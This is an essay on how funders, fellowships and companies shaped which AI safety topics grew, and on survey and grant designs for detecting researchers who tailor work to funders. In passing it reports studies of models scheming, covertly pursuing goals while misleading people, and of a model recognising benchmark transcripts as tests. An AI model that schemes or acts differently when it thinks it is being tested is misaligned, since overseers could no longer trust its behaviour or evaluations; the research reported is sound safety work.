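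Governance, which includes research on AI law and policy, looks more like a wave that began with money. In the genealogy, annual funding rises from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications. Funding nearly tripled in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of that November, so funders weren't just reacting to it. However, the compiler's figures for this rise skip 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to a policy centre at Georgetown University. That grant is bigger than the total for all the years the compiler quotes. Policy researchers also tend to write briefings and reports, which a count of preprints would miss even if they appeared promptly.

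Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $25 million in 2021–2023, before papers on AI control took off. The genealogy counts this as control funding, so control seems to be another topic that was funded before it became popular. But Redwood had a formal research programme on control only by 2023, so the earliest grants probably did what hits-based funders hope for and supported a team that later found its topic.

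The compiler thought agent foundations had faded because donors stopped finding it convincing once experiments on large language models took over. The evidence for this is thin. Research on foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of the genealogy's events up to 2013 (about six of nine) to 6 per cent from 2024 onwards (about five of 82). The number of events hardly changed while the rest of the field grew.

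Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. The compiler warned that event counts reflect how much someone collected, not how much happened, and described all the causal explanations as interpretation.

The funding data don't clearly support the story about donors either. Agent foundations is one of the directions for which the genealogy recorded more money than expected from the number of papers. Donors may have supported it generously, or the search may have missed papers. The phrase "agent foundations" barely appears in preprints before 2024, although the research is much older. If Ruth published her theorem and described it as decision theory, the search could miss it.

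### What newcomers can train in

Funding can also shape topics through the fellowships where many newcomers start. After months of applying for research jobs in AI safety, Garg collected the projects and mentors advertised by four of these fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026). Garg labelled each project by theme to see which topics senior researchers were prioritising when they trained new ones.

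Counting the themes of projects that newcomers can sign up for is a good way to study the training stage of a wave. But mentors propose the projects, so a common theme may be popular with mentors without being popular with funders or applicants. A count from one point in time also can't show a wave without a comparison to earlier years.

Labels are a further problem, since one project can belong to several topics. SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One was a proposal by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop it before it acts. SPAR tagged the project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Counting every tag would count the project three times, and choosing one would leave out the other two topics. Mentors may also add a popular tag to attract applicants,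 which would be reframing aimed at students instead of funders.

Short research programmes favour topics that suit quick experiments, whatever funders want. In summer 2024, the main research phase at MATS lasted ten weeks. That is long enough to test several models or study the inner workings of a small one, but a theorist might need ten weeks just to state a theorem properly. A funder could pay for such a fellowship with no topic in mind and still increase the number of people trained in experiments.

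Organisers can try to counter a wave. After an earlier cohort, the MATS organisers decided that interpretability dominated the programme too much and planned to add governance mentors. By summer 2024 they had at least four. But one fellow in the same cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. People trained in a subject can make it easier for others to enter, long after organisers have tried to change the balance.

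### Evaluations

Funders paid for part of the wave in evaluations through the $19 million in grants, but researchers had started it earlier. ARC Evals, now called METR, began in 2022 and tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release. Apollo Research followed in 2023. Newcomers already had organisations to imitate when Open Philanthropy opened its call in November 2023.

Governments added to the demand for evaluations at about the same time. The UK and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. A company has to test a model to tell whether it has crossed such a threshold, so this promise created work for evaluators regardless of what grantmakers preferred.

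The genealogy's figures for evaluations come mostly from governments:

| Source | Itemised money for evaluations |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5M |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7M |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0M |
| EU AI Office | $9.8M |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | $9.2M |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5M |

Governments account for 79 per cent of this total. That share is probably too high, because the Canadian and Australian figures are multi-year budgets for whole institutes and the last row omits most of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants. If that row were $19 million, Open Philanthropy would account for about 17 per cent, which is a large share for one foundation but not enough to make it the obvious cause.

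New models also create work for evaluators, who have to build a harder test once several models can finish the existing one. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 completed it later the same month.

Evaluations are also fairly cheap, because a researcher can pay to use a company's model instead of training one. Some have produced results that non-specialists can understand. In December 2024 Apollo reported that five of the six leading models it tested were capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while misleading people about it. A student could choose this subject because of that result, without considering which topics get grants.

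Funding still seems to have enlarged the wave of evaluations research and influenced its direction. Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks of agents, so the field probably got more of those and fewer evaluations of other kinds than it would have otherwise. Some of the money surely reached academics who would have studied something else. But Myers found that NIH calls mostly attracted scientists whose work was already close to the topic, which suggests that many of the grantees had been building benchmarks anyway.

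Since 2024, Coefficient's biggest new grants have mostly gone to work other than evaluations. If its call had been keeping evaluations popular, some researchers should have left the subject after that shift, but nobody has published a count that follows the 2024 grantees. Coefficient also still funds this kind of work. Its latest grant to Epoch is more than double its support over the previous four years, and some of it will go to new benchmarks.

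### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers had less reason to follow grants because companies led the field from early on. Chris Olah and his colleagues published the influential Circuits work in March 2020, when he was at OpenAI, and Anthropic began a successor project in 2021. The number of papers roughly doubled, from 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals on interpretability as one of four directions in a call for alignment research. The call does not seem to have set off a wave of interpretability work, since by 2024 the number of interpretability papers had increased about fourfold, compared with about sixfold for AI safety papers as a whole.

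The number of interpretability papers grew faster than the field as a whole only in 2025, when it increased by a factor of 2.6. Companies had recently made the research much cheaper. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people may be able to recognise. Students could now use these tools without paying to train them. The timing suggests that Gemma Scope contributed to the increase, though other things may have too.

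Much of the funding specifically for interpretability came later still, when funders could see that the topic was already popular. Schmidt Sciences closed a call for interpretability proposals in May 2026 and had announced no winners by November. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, announced a $5 million safety fund in September and named interpretability as one of its interests. AI Forge, a US government programme, was offering universities about $1.5 million for a year of work on interpretability and related subjects. Investors had put $50 million, almost 50 times the total of the itemised grants in the genealogy, into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

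Company researchers have also led changes of direction in interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and use experiments to check its progress. In an earlier update in the same series, the team had reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

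Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning reveals less. The team also had to investigate incidents when Claude had misbehaved. A method published in May 2026 that turns a model's internal activity into readable text also gave reason for optimism about practical uses. Using this method, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts as tests, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations.

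Neither team's reasons involved grants, as one would expect from company employees, but their choices can spread to people who depend on grants. Arthur Conmy was once a MATS fellow, worked at Redwood and Google DeepMind, and helped write the DeepMind announcement. He now works at Anthropic and mentors new MATS fellows. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page lists projects on the interpretability of reasoning models and on strange behaviour in models that people already use, and stresses the importance of working fast. His fellows will learn the subject from a company researcher, regardless of who pays their stipends.

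This can still produce conformity, because a newcomer who hopes for a job at Anthropic has good reason to work on the topics its team wants studied. But that pressure would come from an employer, so changing how grantmakers choose projects would do little to reduce it.

Small grants have helped start some unusual research directions. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* reports that four of its regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023. The genealogy treats the mathematics Timaeus uses as a branch of interpretability. Three years later Timaeus had merged with Resolution. The regrantors took a risk on researchers with an unusual approach, and Coefficient made its far larger grant only after they had built an organisation and a reputation.

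Funding therefore explains the popularity of interpretability much less well than that of evaluations. Interpretability developed around company research, lagged behind the rest of the field after a funding call that named it, and attracted many of its dedicated funders once it was already popular. Grants probably had more effect on which students and independent researchers could afford to work on it.

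## How tailoring could be detected

Most researchers in a field may choose similar subjects because they have tailored their work to a funder. Alternatively, the funder may have selected people who already liked those subjects, or persuaded others to take them up. Researchers and funders may also have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, such as an experiment in which a model misled its testers. A count of papers would look the same in all these cases, but the explanations predict different things when circumstances change.

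| Explanation | The funder changes its mind | A researcher gains secure money | Answers are anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | The same people change their topics or descriptions once they hear | Goes back to the project they think best | More people admit to compromises than do so under their own names |
| Selection | Current researchers carry on, but the next grants go to different people | Carries on | Current researchers say the same as in public, and rejected applicants describe other projects |
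| Persuasion | People move only if the funder's new reasons convince them | Carries on | People still give the funder's arguments as their reasons |
| Shared evidence | Nobody moves unless the evidence has changed too | Carries on | People cite the evidence, and so do researchers who never needed the funder |

Several of these causes probably operate at once, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributes. Suppose 100 people work on evaluations, and 15 of them chose the subject only for the money. If all 100 got secure incomes, about 15 should leave the subject, regardless of how the other 85 came to it. The number who leave can therefore be used to estimate tailoring, but not to separate the other three explanations.

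To separate tailoring from other causes of a shift towards evaluations, an investigator would need to look at people who don't depend on the funder. If company staff and academics with permanent jobs moved towards evaluations at the same time as grantees, shared evidence would be a likely cause. If the change came mostly from new grantees replacing people who had left, selection would be more likely. Persuasion is hard to tell from shared evidence, because a good argument usually cites evidence. Timing may be the best clue, since people who were persuaded should move after the funder publishes its reasons, while people following the evidence may move before.

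These predictions are only tendencies. Ruth might get five years' salary and still stay with her tests because she has forgotten half the mathematics. Another researcher might leave evaluations because secure funding let them take a risk, even though no funder had discouraged the riskier project.

There are at least five ways to look for tailoring, and each would miss something.

| Design | Data needed | What it estimates | Main flaw |
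|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about unconditional money | Answers from current, rejected and former researchers | Share who would change projects | The money is imaginary |
| List experiment | About 1,500 anonymous answers | Share who have tailored their work | The field is too small |
| Before-and-after comparison | Dated funding changes, and papers sorted by topic | Effect of a funding change on a topic | Few usable events, with several possible causes |
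| Proposals compared with papers | Full proposals and later publications | Share of projects that differ from their descriptions | Honest projects change too |
| One proposal in two framings | Graders willing to score test proposals | Points gained from a favoured description | It tests graders, and applicants may behave differently |

### Asking about unconditional money

An investigator could ask researchers what they work on now and what they would work on if a donor covered their salary and research costs for five years, whatever the subject. As in the Fast Grants survey, though, some might change subject only because the money was secure.

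Splitting survey respondents into two groups at random would help detect tailoring. One group would imagine having five years of funding for any subject. The other would imagine the same grant, but would have to name one subject for the field's main funder to approve or refuse. Both grants would last five years, so a difference in the groups' choices would come from the need for approval. If 40 per cent of the first group chose theory and only 25 per cent of the second did, about 15 per cent of researchers would be giving up theory to win approval. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error for that difference would be about 10 percentage points.

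A survey could measure how much people mind giving up their preferred project by asking for a dollar amount instead of a yes-or-no answer. Myers and Tham asked professors a question of this kind about grant length in the second half of their survey. They described two imaginary grants, one short and one long, and gave the amount of the short one. Each professor then said how much money the long one would have to provide to be equally attractive. On average, professors would give up roughly $50,000 to have a grant for an extra year.

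A survey could ask AI safety researchers how much funding they would give up to choose their own subject. Suppose Ruth is offered $100,000 to build tests. If she says a $70,000 grant that she could spend on anything would be just as attractive, she would give up $30,000 for that freedom. Someone who says the unrestricted grant would also have to be $100,000 has no wish to change subject. The answers would distinguish researchers who slightly prefer another project from those who have given up something they care about a lot.

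The answers might be unreliable, since respondents can say they would choose a difficult theorem without ever having to work on it. Myers and Tham could partly check honesty because some of the professors worked at institutions that publish salaries. About three-quarters of these professors reported a salary within 30 per cent of the public figure. An AI safety survey could compare the projects people say they are working on with public lists of grants. That would test whether respondents were careful and truthful about facts, but they could still be wrong about what they would do with money they don't have.

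A low response rate could be a bigger problem. Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 people, and 3.3 per cent completed the survey. The same rate among the 1,100 people estimated to work full-time in AI safety in 2025 would produce 37 completed surveys. An investigator would need help from organisations that researchers trust, and even then the people most worried about funders might not respond.

Myers and Tham also checked whether non-response had biased their results. They randomly varied the rewards and reminders that people received, which raised the completion rate from about 1.9 per cent to 4.5 per cent, and found little sign that people who needed more encouragement had different preferences about money and time. An AI safety survey could send extra reminders to a random half of the field. If that half reported more tailoring, the people who never replied would probably report more still.

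The survey should also include rejected applicants and people who have left the field, because otherwise it would miss selection completely.

A funder could go further and offer real money by lottery. Myers and Tham considered a field experiment too expensive for their questions, because the median grant at the universities they studied was $300,000 over three years. Paying an AI safety researcher's salary costs less than running a laboratory. Thirty grants of $100,000 a year for five years would cost $15 million, about 1.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026.

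If 15 of the 30 winners had changed subject after two years, compared with five of 30 losing entrants, the estimated effect would be 33 percentage points, give or take about 22 points. A lottery of this size could therefore detect only a large effect. It also couldn't separate the effect of being free to choose a subject from the effect of having secure funding, unless some winners got equally long grants for a fixed subject.

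### Hiding the answer in a list

Even an anonymous survey might not get honest answers about the past, because a job title and research subject may be enough to identify someone in a small field. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them.

Half the respondents might count how many of four ordinary statements apply to them: that they work mostly from home, have reviewed a paper this year, have lived in three countries, and have changed employer since 2023. The other half would get the same four plus a fifth, that they have dropped the project they thought best for one that was easier to fund. If the first group's average answer is 1.8 and the second's is 2.0, about 20 per cent of the second group have dropped a project. An individual answer in the second group reveals whether that person has done so only if it is zero or five.

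*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a study of vote buying in Kenya. After the 2007 election, researchers asked some voters whether a politician or party had given them money, and others whether they had voted for someone because of such money. They asked both directly and through list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. The average count was about 1.73 on the ordinary list and 1.96 on the list that also included voting for money, which suggests that about 23 per cent had done so. Significantly fewer people admitted this when asked directly. But people were about as willing to admit receiving money when asked directly as they were in the list experiment. AI safety researchers might likewise talk freely about their grants while hiding what they did to get them.

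The list makes answers safer by adding noise, so it needs a lot of people. Suppose answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. With n people in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the averages is:

1.96 × √(2/n)

A margin of 10 percentage points requires n = 2 × (1.96/0.10)², or about 770 people in each of the two groups. The experiment would need about 1,540 people, 40 per cent more than the field's estimated full-time workforce.

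| Who answers | Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 330 people, 30% of the field | One list | ±22 |
| 550 people, half the field | One list | ±17 |
| 550 people, half the field | Two lists | ±12 |
| 1,100 people, everyone | One list | ±12 |
| 550 people, half the field | Direct question | ±4 |

If 330 people took part and the estimate was 20 per cent, the true figure could be anything from zero to 42 per cent. Surveying the whole field would still leave a wide margin of error because nobody sees both versions of the list.

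There appears to be no newer count of full-time workers. The field has probably grown since 2025, and one estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone. Including them might make the experiment large enough. But many fellows have never applied for a grant, so a low rate of tailoring among them would be weak evidence about people like Ruth. The experiment would have to exclude staff at AI companies and government institutes from the 1,100 for the same reason.

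Better lists somewhat reduce the number of people needed. In the experiments that Blair and colleagues reviewed, answers to the ordinary statements varied a little less than in the calculation above. With their average figures, a margin of 10 points would take about 1,290 people. An investigator can also choose ordinary statements that rarely apply to the same person, such as working mostly from home and working mostly in an office. This keeps most answers in the middle of the range, so the estimate is more precise and fewer people are exposed by answering zero or five.

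A double list experiment helps more, because it cuts the required number of people roughly in half. Everyone answers two lists of different ordinary statements, and the sensitive statement appears on the first list for half of them and on the second for the others. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used this method. Only about 1 per cent of respondents said that every statement applied to them when the list included the sensitive one, so few revealed their answer to it. The paper found no evidence that the sensitive statement changed how people answered the ordinary ones. The estimates differed by 6.7 percentage points depending on which list came first, though chance could explain this.

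Asking a direct question as well can also make the estimate more precise. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2013) counts everyone who admits the behaviour and uses the list only for those who deny it. Suppose 20 per cent of AI safety researchers openly say they dropped their best project for money. Among the other 80 per cent, the average answer is 0.1 higher when the list includes the sensitive statement. The estimated total is then 20 per cent plus a tenth of 80 per cent, or 28 per cent. In the paper's applications, this method reduced the variance of the estimates by 12 to 50 per cent.

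Researchers can also check the method using people who openly admit to dropping a project. Among them, adding the sensitive statement should raise the average answer by exactly one. If it rises by only 0.6, some people have misread the question or lied. The method assumes that nobody falsely confesses, which may not hold here. A rejected applicant who is angry with a funder might exaggerate how much they had changed to please it, which would make the estimate too high.

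For surveying AI safety researchers, an anonymous direct question is probably better than a list experiment. Blair and colleagues compared the two methods across 264 list experiments and found that the bias in direct answers was typically smaller than 10 percentage points. By their formula, a list experiment with 330 people is more accurate on average only if that bias is larger than about 10 points. The bias could be that large if researchers are very afraid of funders. People in authoritarian countries, for example, overstated their support for the regime by about 14 points on average.

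Blair and colleagues expect bias only when respondents have someone in mind who might learn their answer, prefers a particular answer, and could punish them for giving another. Respondents would be less likely to believe that a grantmaker might learn their answers if the survey were run by a university with no ties to the funders, didn't ask for exact job titles, and reported results only for large groups. But these measures wouldn't detect a compromise that Ruth no longer recognises as one.

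### Comparing topics before and after a funding change

Records of published work avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what people say. An investigator could choose a funding change with a known date and compare the affected topic with similar topics where funding stayed the same. Suppose a funder launches a call for research on evaluations, and the number of papers on them rises from 100 to 180 a year. If papers on comparable topics rise from 100 to 150 over the same period, the number on evaluations would probably have reached about 150 without the call. The estimated effect of the call is the difference between 150 and 180 papers, an increase of 20 per cent.

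In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used this kind of comparison to study what happens to a subject when a leading scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in their last five years, a program found other papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. They treated each group of papers as a small subfield.

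Azoulay and colleagues compared 3,076 subfields built around papers by eminent scientists who died with 31,142 built around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The central papers in matched subfields appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields had followed similar paths. The researchers left out the dead scientists' own papers, so the results show what other people did.

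| Papers in the subfield after the death | Change compared with matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By everyone | +5%, but could be chance |
| By the scientist's former co-authors | −21% |
| By other scientists | +9% |
| By other scientists, top 1% for citations | +38% |
| By other scientists, least-cited quarter | −3%, but could be chance |

The effects grew over time. After five years, the additional papers by other scientists had made up for those that former co-authors no longer wrote. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its main questions but drew on newer research from outside it, and their papers were less likely to cite earlier work in the subfield.

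The dead scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such prominent figures. Their finding that the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists, compared with 4 per cent for the rest, supports this.

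Money may still have mattered indirectly. Among subfields that lost one of the more highly cited scientists, outsiders' papers increased by about 14 per cent where few of the scientist's co-authors had sat on NIH panels. Where more of them had, the estimate was a fall of about 8 per cent, though it was very imprecise. The two groups of subfields could also have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the panels kept outsiders away.

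The study is good evidence that researchers sometimes avoid a subject because of who is in it, even when that person has little formal power over them, but it didn't examine tailoring to funders. Outsiders may have worried about hostile reviews, or reasonably thought that the leading scientist would get to the best results first. Azoulay and colleagues also warned against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Ruth's part of AI safety looks more like mathematics than like a medical laboratory.

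This design also needs a lot of data. Azoulay and colleagues had over 34,000 subfields, whereas the 2026 genealogy of AI safety divides the whole field into 18 research directions. With so few topics, one unusual year can look like the effect of a funder. In the invented example of the evaluations call, random variation in the four paper counts alone would make the 20 per cent effect compatible with anything from a 16 per cent fall to a 71 per cent rise.

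Funding changes are also harder to interpret than deaths. A funder may launch a call because a topic is already growing, and the call will then seem to have caused growth that would have happened anyway. An investigator should check that the affected topic and the topics it is compared with were growing at the same rate for several years before the call. Work on evaluations might well fail this check, since its growth began before Open Philanthropy's call.

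Applicants may also hear about a funder's change in priorities before it is announced. Azoulay and colleagues could look separately at sudden deaths, about 41 per cent of the total, because scientists with long illnesses might have arranged who would take over their subjects. Grant changes have no obvious equivalent to a sudden death, because funders usually tell existing grantees first, as Good Ventures did before it announced its 2024 withdrawal from some areas.

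That withdrawal may still be the best available test, because Good Ventures partly reversed it in October 2025. Researchers who left digital minds because of the funding should have started to return, while those who had lost interest should have stayed away. Tracking individuals through the withdrawal and its reversal would reveal more than counting papers, because the count could also recover if new people replaced the old researchers, which would not suggest tailoring. But very few people worked on digital minds, and other donors could have kept some of them in the subject throughout.

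### Comparing proposals with the papers that follow

If researchers reframe their work to suit a funder, what they propose should differ from what they publish. Independent readers could identify the main subject of each proposal and of the papers that came from it, without seeing the names of the researcher or funder. If many proposals about evaluations led to papers about theory, the applicants may have been describing theory in the funder's terms.

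Projects also change for good reasons, so a mismatch between a grant proposal and the resulting papers isn't enough to show tailoring. Comparing targeted grants with grants open to any subject would help. Suppose 30 of 100 grants from a call for proposals on evaluations led mostly to papers on other subjects, and 12 of 100 open grants led mostly to papers on subjects other than those proposed. The difference of 18 percentage points would be a better estimate than the full 30% of how often applicants reframed their work to fit the call. This assumes that both groups of projects were equally likely to change direction for scientific reasons.

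A program could read many more documents than people could, but its mistakes can create a false gap between proposals and papers. In the European and American health study that used one, the program classified about 82 per cent of proposals and 95 per cent of papers correctly. Suppose exactly 20 per cent of each are about theory, and the program is as likely to misclassify a theory document as any other. It would label 31 per cent of the proposals and 23 per cent of the papers as theory. An investigator should have people check a sample of both kinds of document and correct for the errors.

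Comparing descriptions of the same project written for different funders would be even better. If Ruth calls her theorem groundwork for tests in one application and a contribution to decision theory in another, a reader of both can see that she has changed the description without waiting for her papers. This still wouldn't show that she misled anyone, because both descriptions could be accurate.

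Neither comparison can detect project substitution. Once Ruth gives up the theorem and builds the tests, her proposal and her papers agree. To catch this, an investigator would need a record of what she wanted to do before she thought about money. For example, a fellowship could ask new researchers to write down their three best project ideas and keep the answers sealed for two years. The investigator could then see which ideas became grant applications. People drop ideas for many reasons, so the investigator would also have to ask the researchers whether they still thought their unused ideas were good, and compare those who relied on grants with fellows who took jobs that didn't depend on them.

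### Giving graders one proposal in two framings

An experiment with graders could show whether reframing proposals would help researchers. The experimenters would write two versions of each test proposal with the same methods, budget, staff and expected results. One version might present a theorem as a contribution to mathematics and the other as groundwork for evaluations. Each grader would see only one version, chosen at random, and the difference between the average scores would show how much reframing helps.

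This could work with fewer people than the list experiment, because each grader can score several proposals. Suppose 40 graders each scored ten proposals, five in each framing, on the Long-Term Future Fund's scale of −5 to +5, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2. The margin of error would be about 0.4 points. The fund once raised its threshold by roughly that much, so the experiment could detect an effect big enough to change some decisions, at least for those ten proposals.

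Recruiting 40 graders would be difficult because the field has few professional grantmakers. Part-time recommenders and former fund managers could fill the remaining places. The graders should know in advance that some proposals are tests, since secretly sending them false applications would waste time needed for real ones. But graders who know this may be more careful than usual, and nobody loses a grant if a grader makes a mistake.

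A higher score for one framing wouldn't necessarily mean that graders were biased. An applicant who presents a theorem as groundwork for evaluations may seem more likely to work with people who build them, and a grader could reasonably value that. Stating the applicant's collaboration plans in both versions would reduce this problem.

A third version could change the project itself, so that the applicant really would build tests. If the new description added 0.2 points and the new project added 1.5, applicants could raise their scores much more by changing the project than by rewording its description.

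Even if the framing made no difference, the result could show Ruth that she is wrong about graders. It couldn't show how many applicants share her belief, and graders might still prefer evaluations so strongly that no description of a theorem would get a high score. Before publishing the results, an investigator should therefore ask applicants to predict them. If applicants expected the favoured framing to add a full point and it added nothing, they would be rewriting their proposals for no benefit.

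### Which data are available

Data on grants and published research are fairly easy to get. Manifund's *Trace* lists AI safety grants, the genealogy dates many funding events, and Garg collected fellowship projects. Another public dataset covers the 2,328 AI safety papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, sorted into 17 topics. Azoulay and colleagues have published their replication data, so anyone adapting their method can see how the original study worked.

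Someone could start a before-and-after comparison with these sources now. But grant lists have gaps and give only short descriptions, and the conference papers leave out much of the research that appears in reports and on forums, so the data might never include Ruth's theorem. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers are about agent foundations, too few to detect a change in one year.

Funders mostly keep rejected proposals and graders' scores private. Without these, an outsider can't work out the success rate for each topic, and could compare proposals with papers only for successful applicants. Funders have good reasons for this privacy, since a proposal may contain unpublished ideas or personal information. They could still let an outside researcher study the files under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals.

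The Long-Term Future Fund's old applications would be especially useful, if its managers have kept them, because the fund supported many individuals and scored proposals numerically. A researcher could check whether rejected applicants reapplied on a different topic, and whether their scores improved. Because the fund has closed, applicants couldn't use the findings to win grants from it.

The survey about unconditional money should come first because it needs no private files, can detect project substitution, and can include people who have left the field. About 400 responses would be enough to compare the group that could choose any subject with the group that needed a funder's approval. Paying each respondent $50 would cost $20,000, less than many grants to individual researchers. The same survey could include an anonymous, direct question about past projects, placed after the imaginary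 grants so that it doesn't reveal beforehand what the investigators are looking for.

The investigators should publish their plan before they collect any answers, including how they will decide whether two projects are on different subjects. Otherwise they could count every small change as tailoring, or none. With 200 people in each group, a difference close to zero would make an effect much larger than 10 percentage points unlikely among the people who answered. A difference of 25 points would be strong evidence that expected approval changes what respondents propose, and would give funders a good reason to give the next study access to their files.

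## Grantmaking procedures that strengthen or weaken tailoring

Funders can change how they give money away without waiting for such a study. Ruth tailors her work because she has guessed what a funder likes and she expects to gain by matching it. A funder can help her guess more accurately or reduce what she gains by matching, but some procedures do one at the expense of the other.

### Published scoring rubrics

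Jason Green-Lowe, who struggled to interpret the refusals his lobbying group received, wanted AI safety funders to copy the scoring system from an earlier job, in which he spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Most applicants could work out whether they would keep their funding.

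He wanted AI safety funders to award points for things like meetings, papers or laws per dollar, and to let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why in writing. He thought this would discipline the grantmakers and let outsiders criticise their priorities. He estimated that half a per cent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants would pay for at least $600,000 a year of staff time to do this.

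Suppose a fund awards up to 40 points for a project's value if it succeeds, 30 for the applicant's record and 30 for results within a year, and funds any project that scores at least 70. Ruth's theorem scores 36, 24 and 6, a total of 66, while the tests she could build instead would score 20, 24 and 28, a total of 72. If she can see the rubric, she may notice that adding a two-week experiment would earn the theorem another five points, enough to get it funded. Without the rubric, she might decide after a refusal that the fund dislikes theory, and build the tests. Publishing the rubric could therefore save her project with only a small addition. But other theorists will notice the same thing, and the fund may end up paying for many two-week experiments that the applicants had little interest in doing.

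That is a mild version of the grantmaker's objection that groups would book pointless meetings to raise their scores. Green-Lowe replied that a funder can add points for the quality of meetings, and that gaming a five-page rubric is rarely worth the trouble for a $1 million grant. His reply is more convincing for housing than for research, since a shelter can't easily fake clean beds. In the same essay, he argued that nobody can say what it would mean for a governance paper to succeed, and that citations are a poor guide to whether it made anyone safer. A research rubric would therefore have to reward proxies for success, and applicants would tailor their work to those proxies.

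Shared criteria don't make funding decisions very predictable. NIH reviewers have written criteria and a numerical scale. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers judge 25 applications and found no agreement about which were better. All 25 projects eventually won funding, so the differences in quality may have been small. But an applicant who scores just below the funding threshold could easily mistake the effect of a reviewer's mood for evidence of what the criteria reward.

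A funder could instead score every project on one quantity. A Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders count "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Suppose Ruth's theorem has a 1.5 per cent chance of being useful and, if useful, would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That is 100 micro-dooms if the theorem is useful and 1.5 on average. The unit has no bias towards any subject, but nobody can check the estimated risk reduction, so applicants have a strong incentive to inflate it. The manager later concluded that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment.

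For funds whose staff disagree, Green-Lowe proposed that each grantmaker publish their own priorities. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* does this for one grantmaker, whose interests include technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. In Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, which describes a $1 million round of small grants, the reviewer Gavin Leech asks for critiques, evaluations and "weird maybe-cool ideas". Ruth could take her theorem, unchanged, to the grantmaker who seems most likely to want it. Publishing individual priorities takes less work than writing a rubric for a whole fund, but it only helps if the priorities differ. If a dozen grantmakers all asked for evaluations, Ruth would be even more sure that she should build the tests.

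### Several judges, each with a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) turns differences in taste into grants through the S-process, in which "S" stands for simulation.

1. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for an applicant at every level of funding. The first $50,000 of a theorist's salary might be worth far more than the next $50,000.
2. The donor makes similar estimates for the recommenders, to decide how much money to entrust to each.
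3. A program simulates the recommenders spending their budgets a little at a time. Each one pays for whatever they value most, given what every applicant already has.
4. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the program runs again.
5. The donor makes any final adjustments and approves the grants.

Suppose three recommenders each have $100,000 and rate three projects by the value of each dollar the project would receive. For simplicity, this value stays the same until the project has all the money it can use.

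| Project | Can use | Ratings | Grant if the fund averages ratings | Grant under the S-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's theorem | $90,000 | 9, 1, 1 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Tests for language models | $200,000 | 5, 5, 5 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Training course | $100,000 | 4, 4, 4 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The theorem's average rating is 3.7, below the course's 4, so a fund that averaged ratings would have no money left for it. Under the S-process, the recommender who loves the theorem funds it in full. SFF has said the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds moderately good. In one earlier round, main-track judges recommended about $1.5 million for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, while freedom-track judges recommended $42,000 and fairness-track judges recommended nothing.

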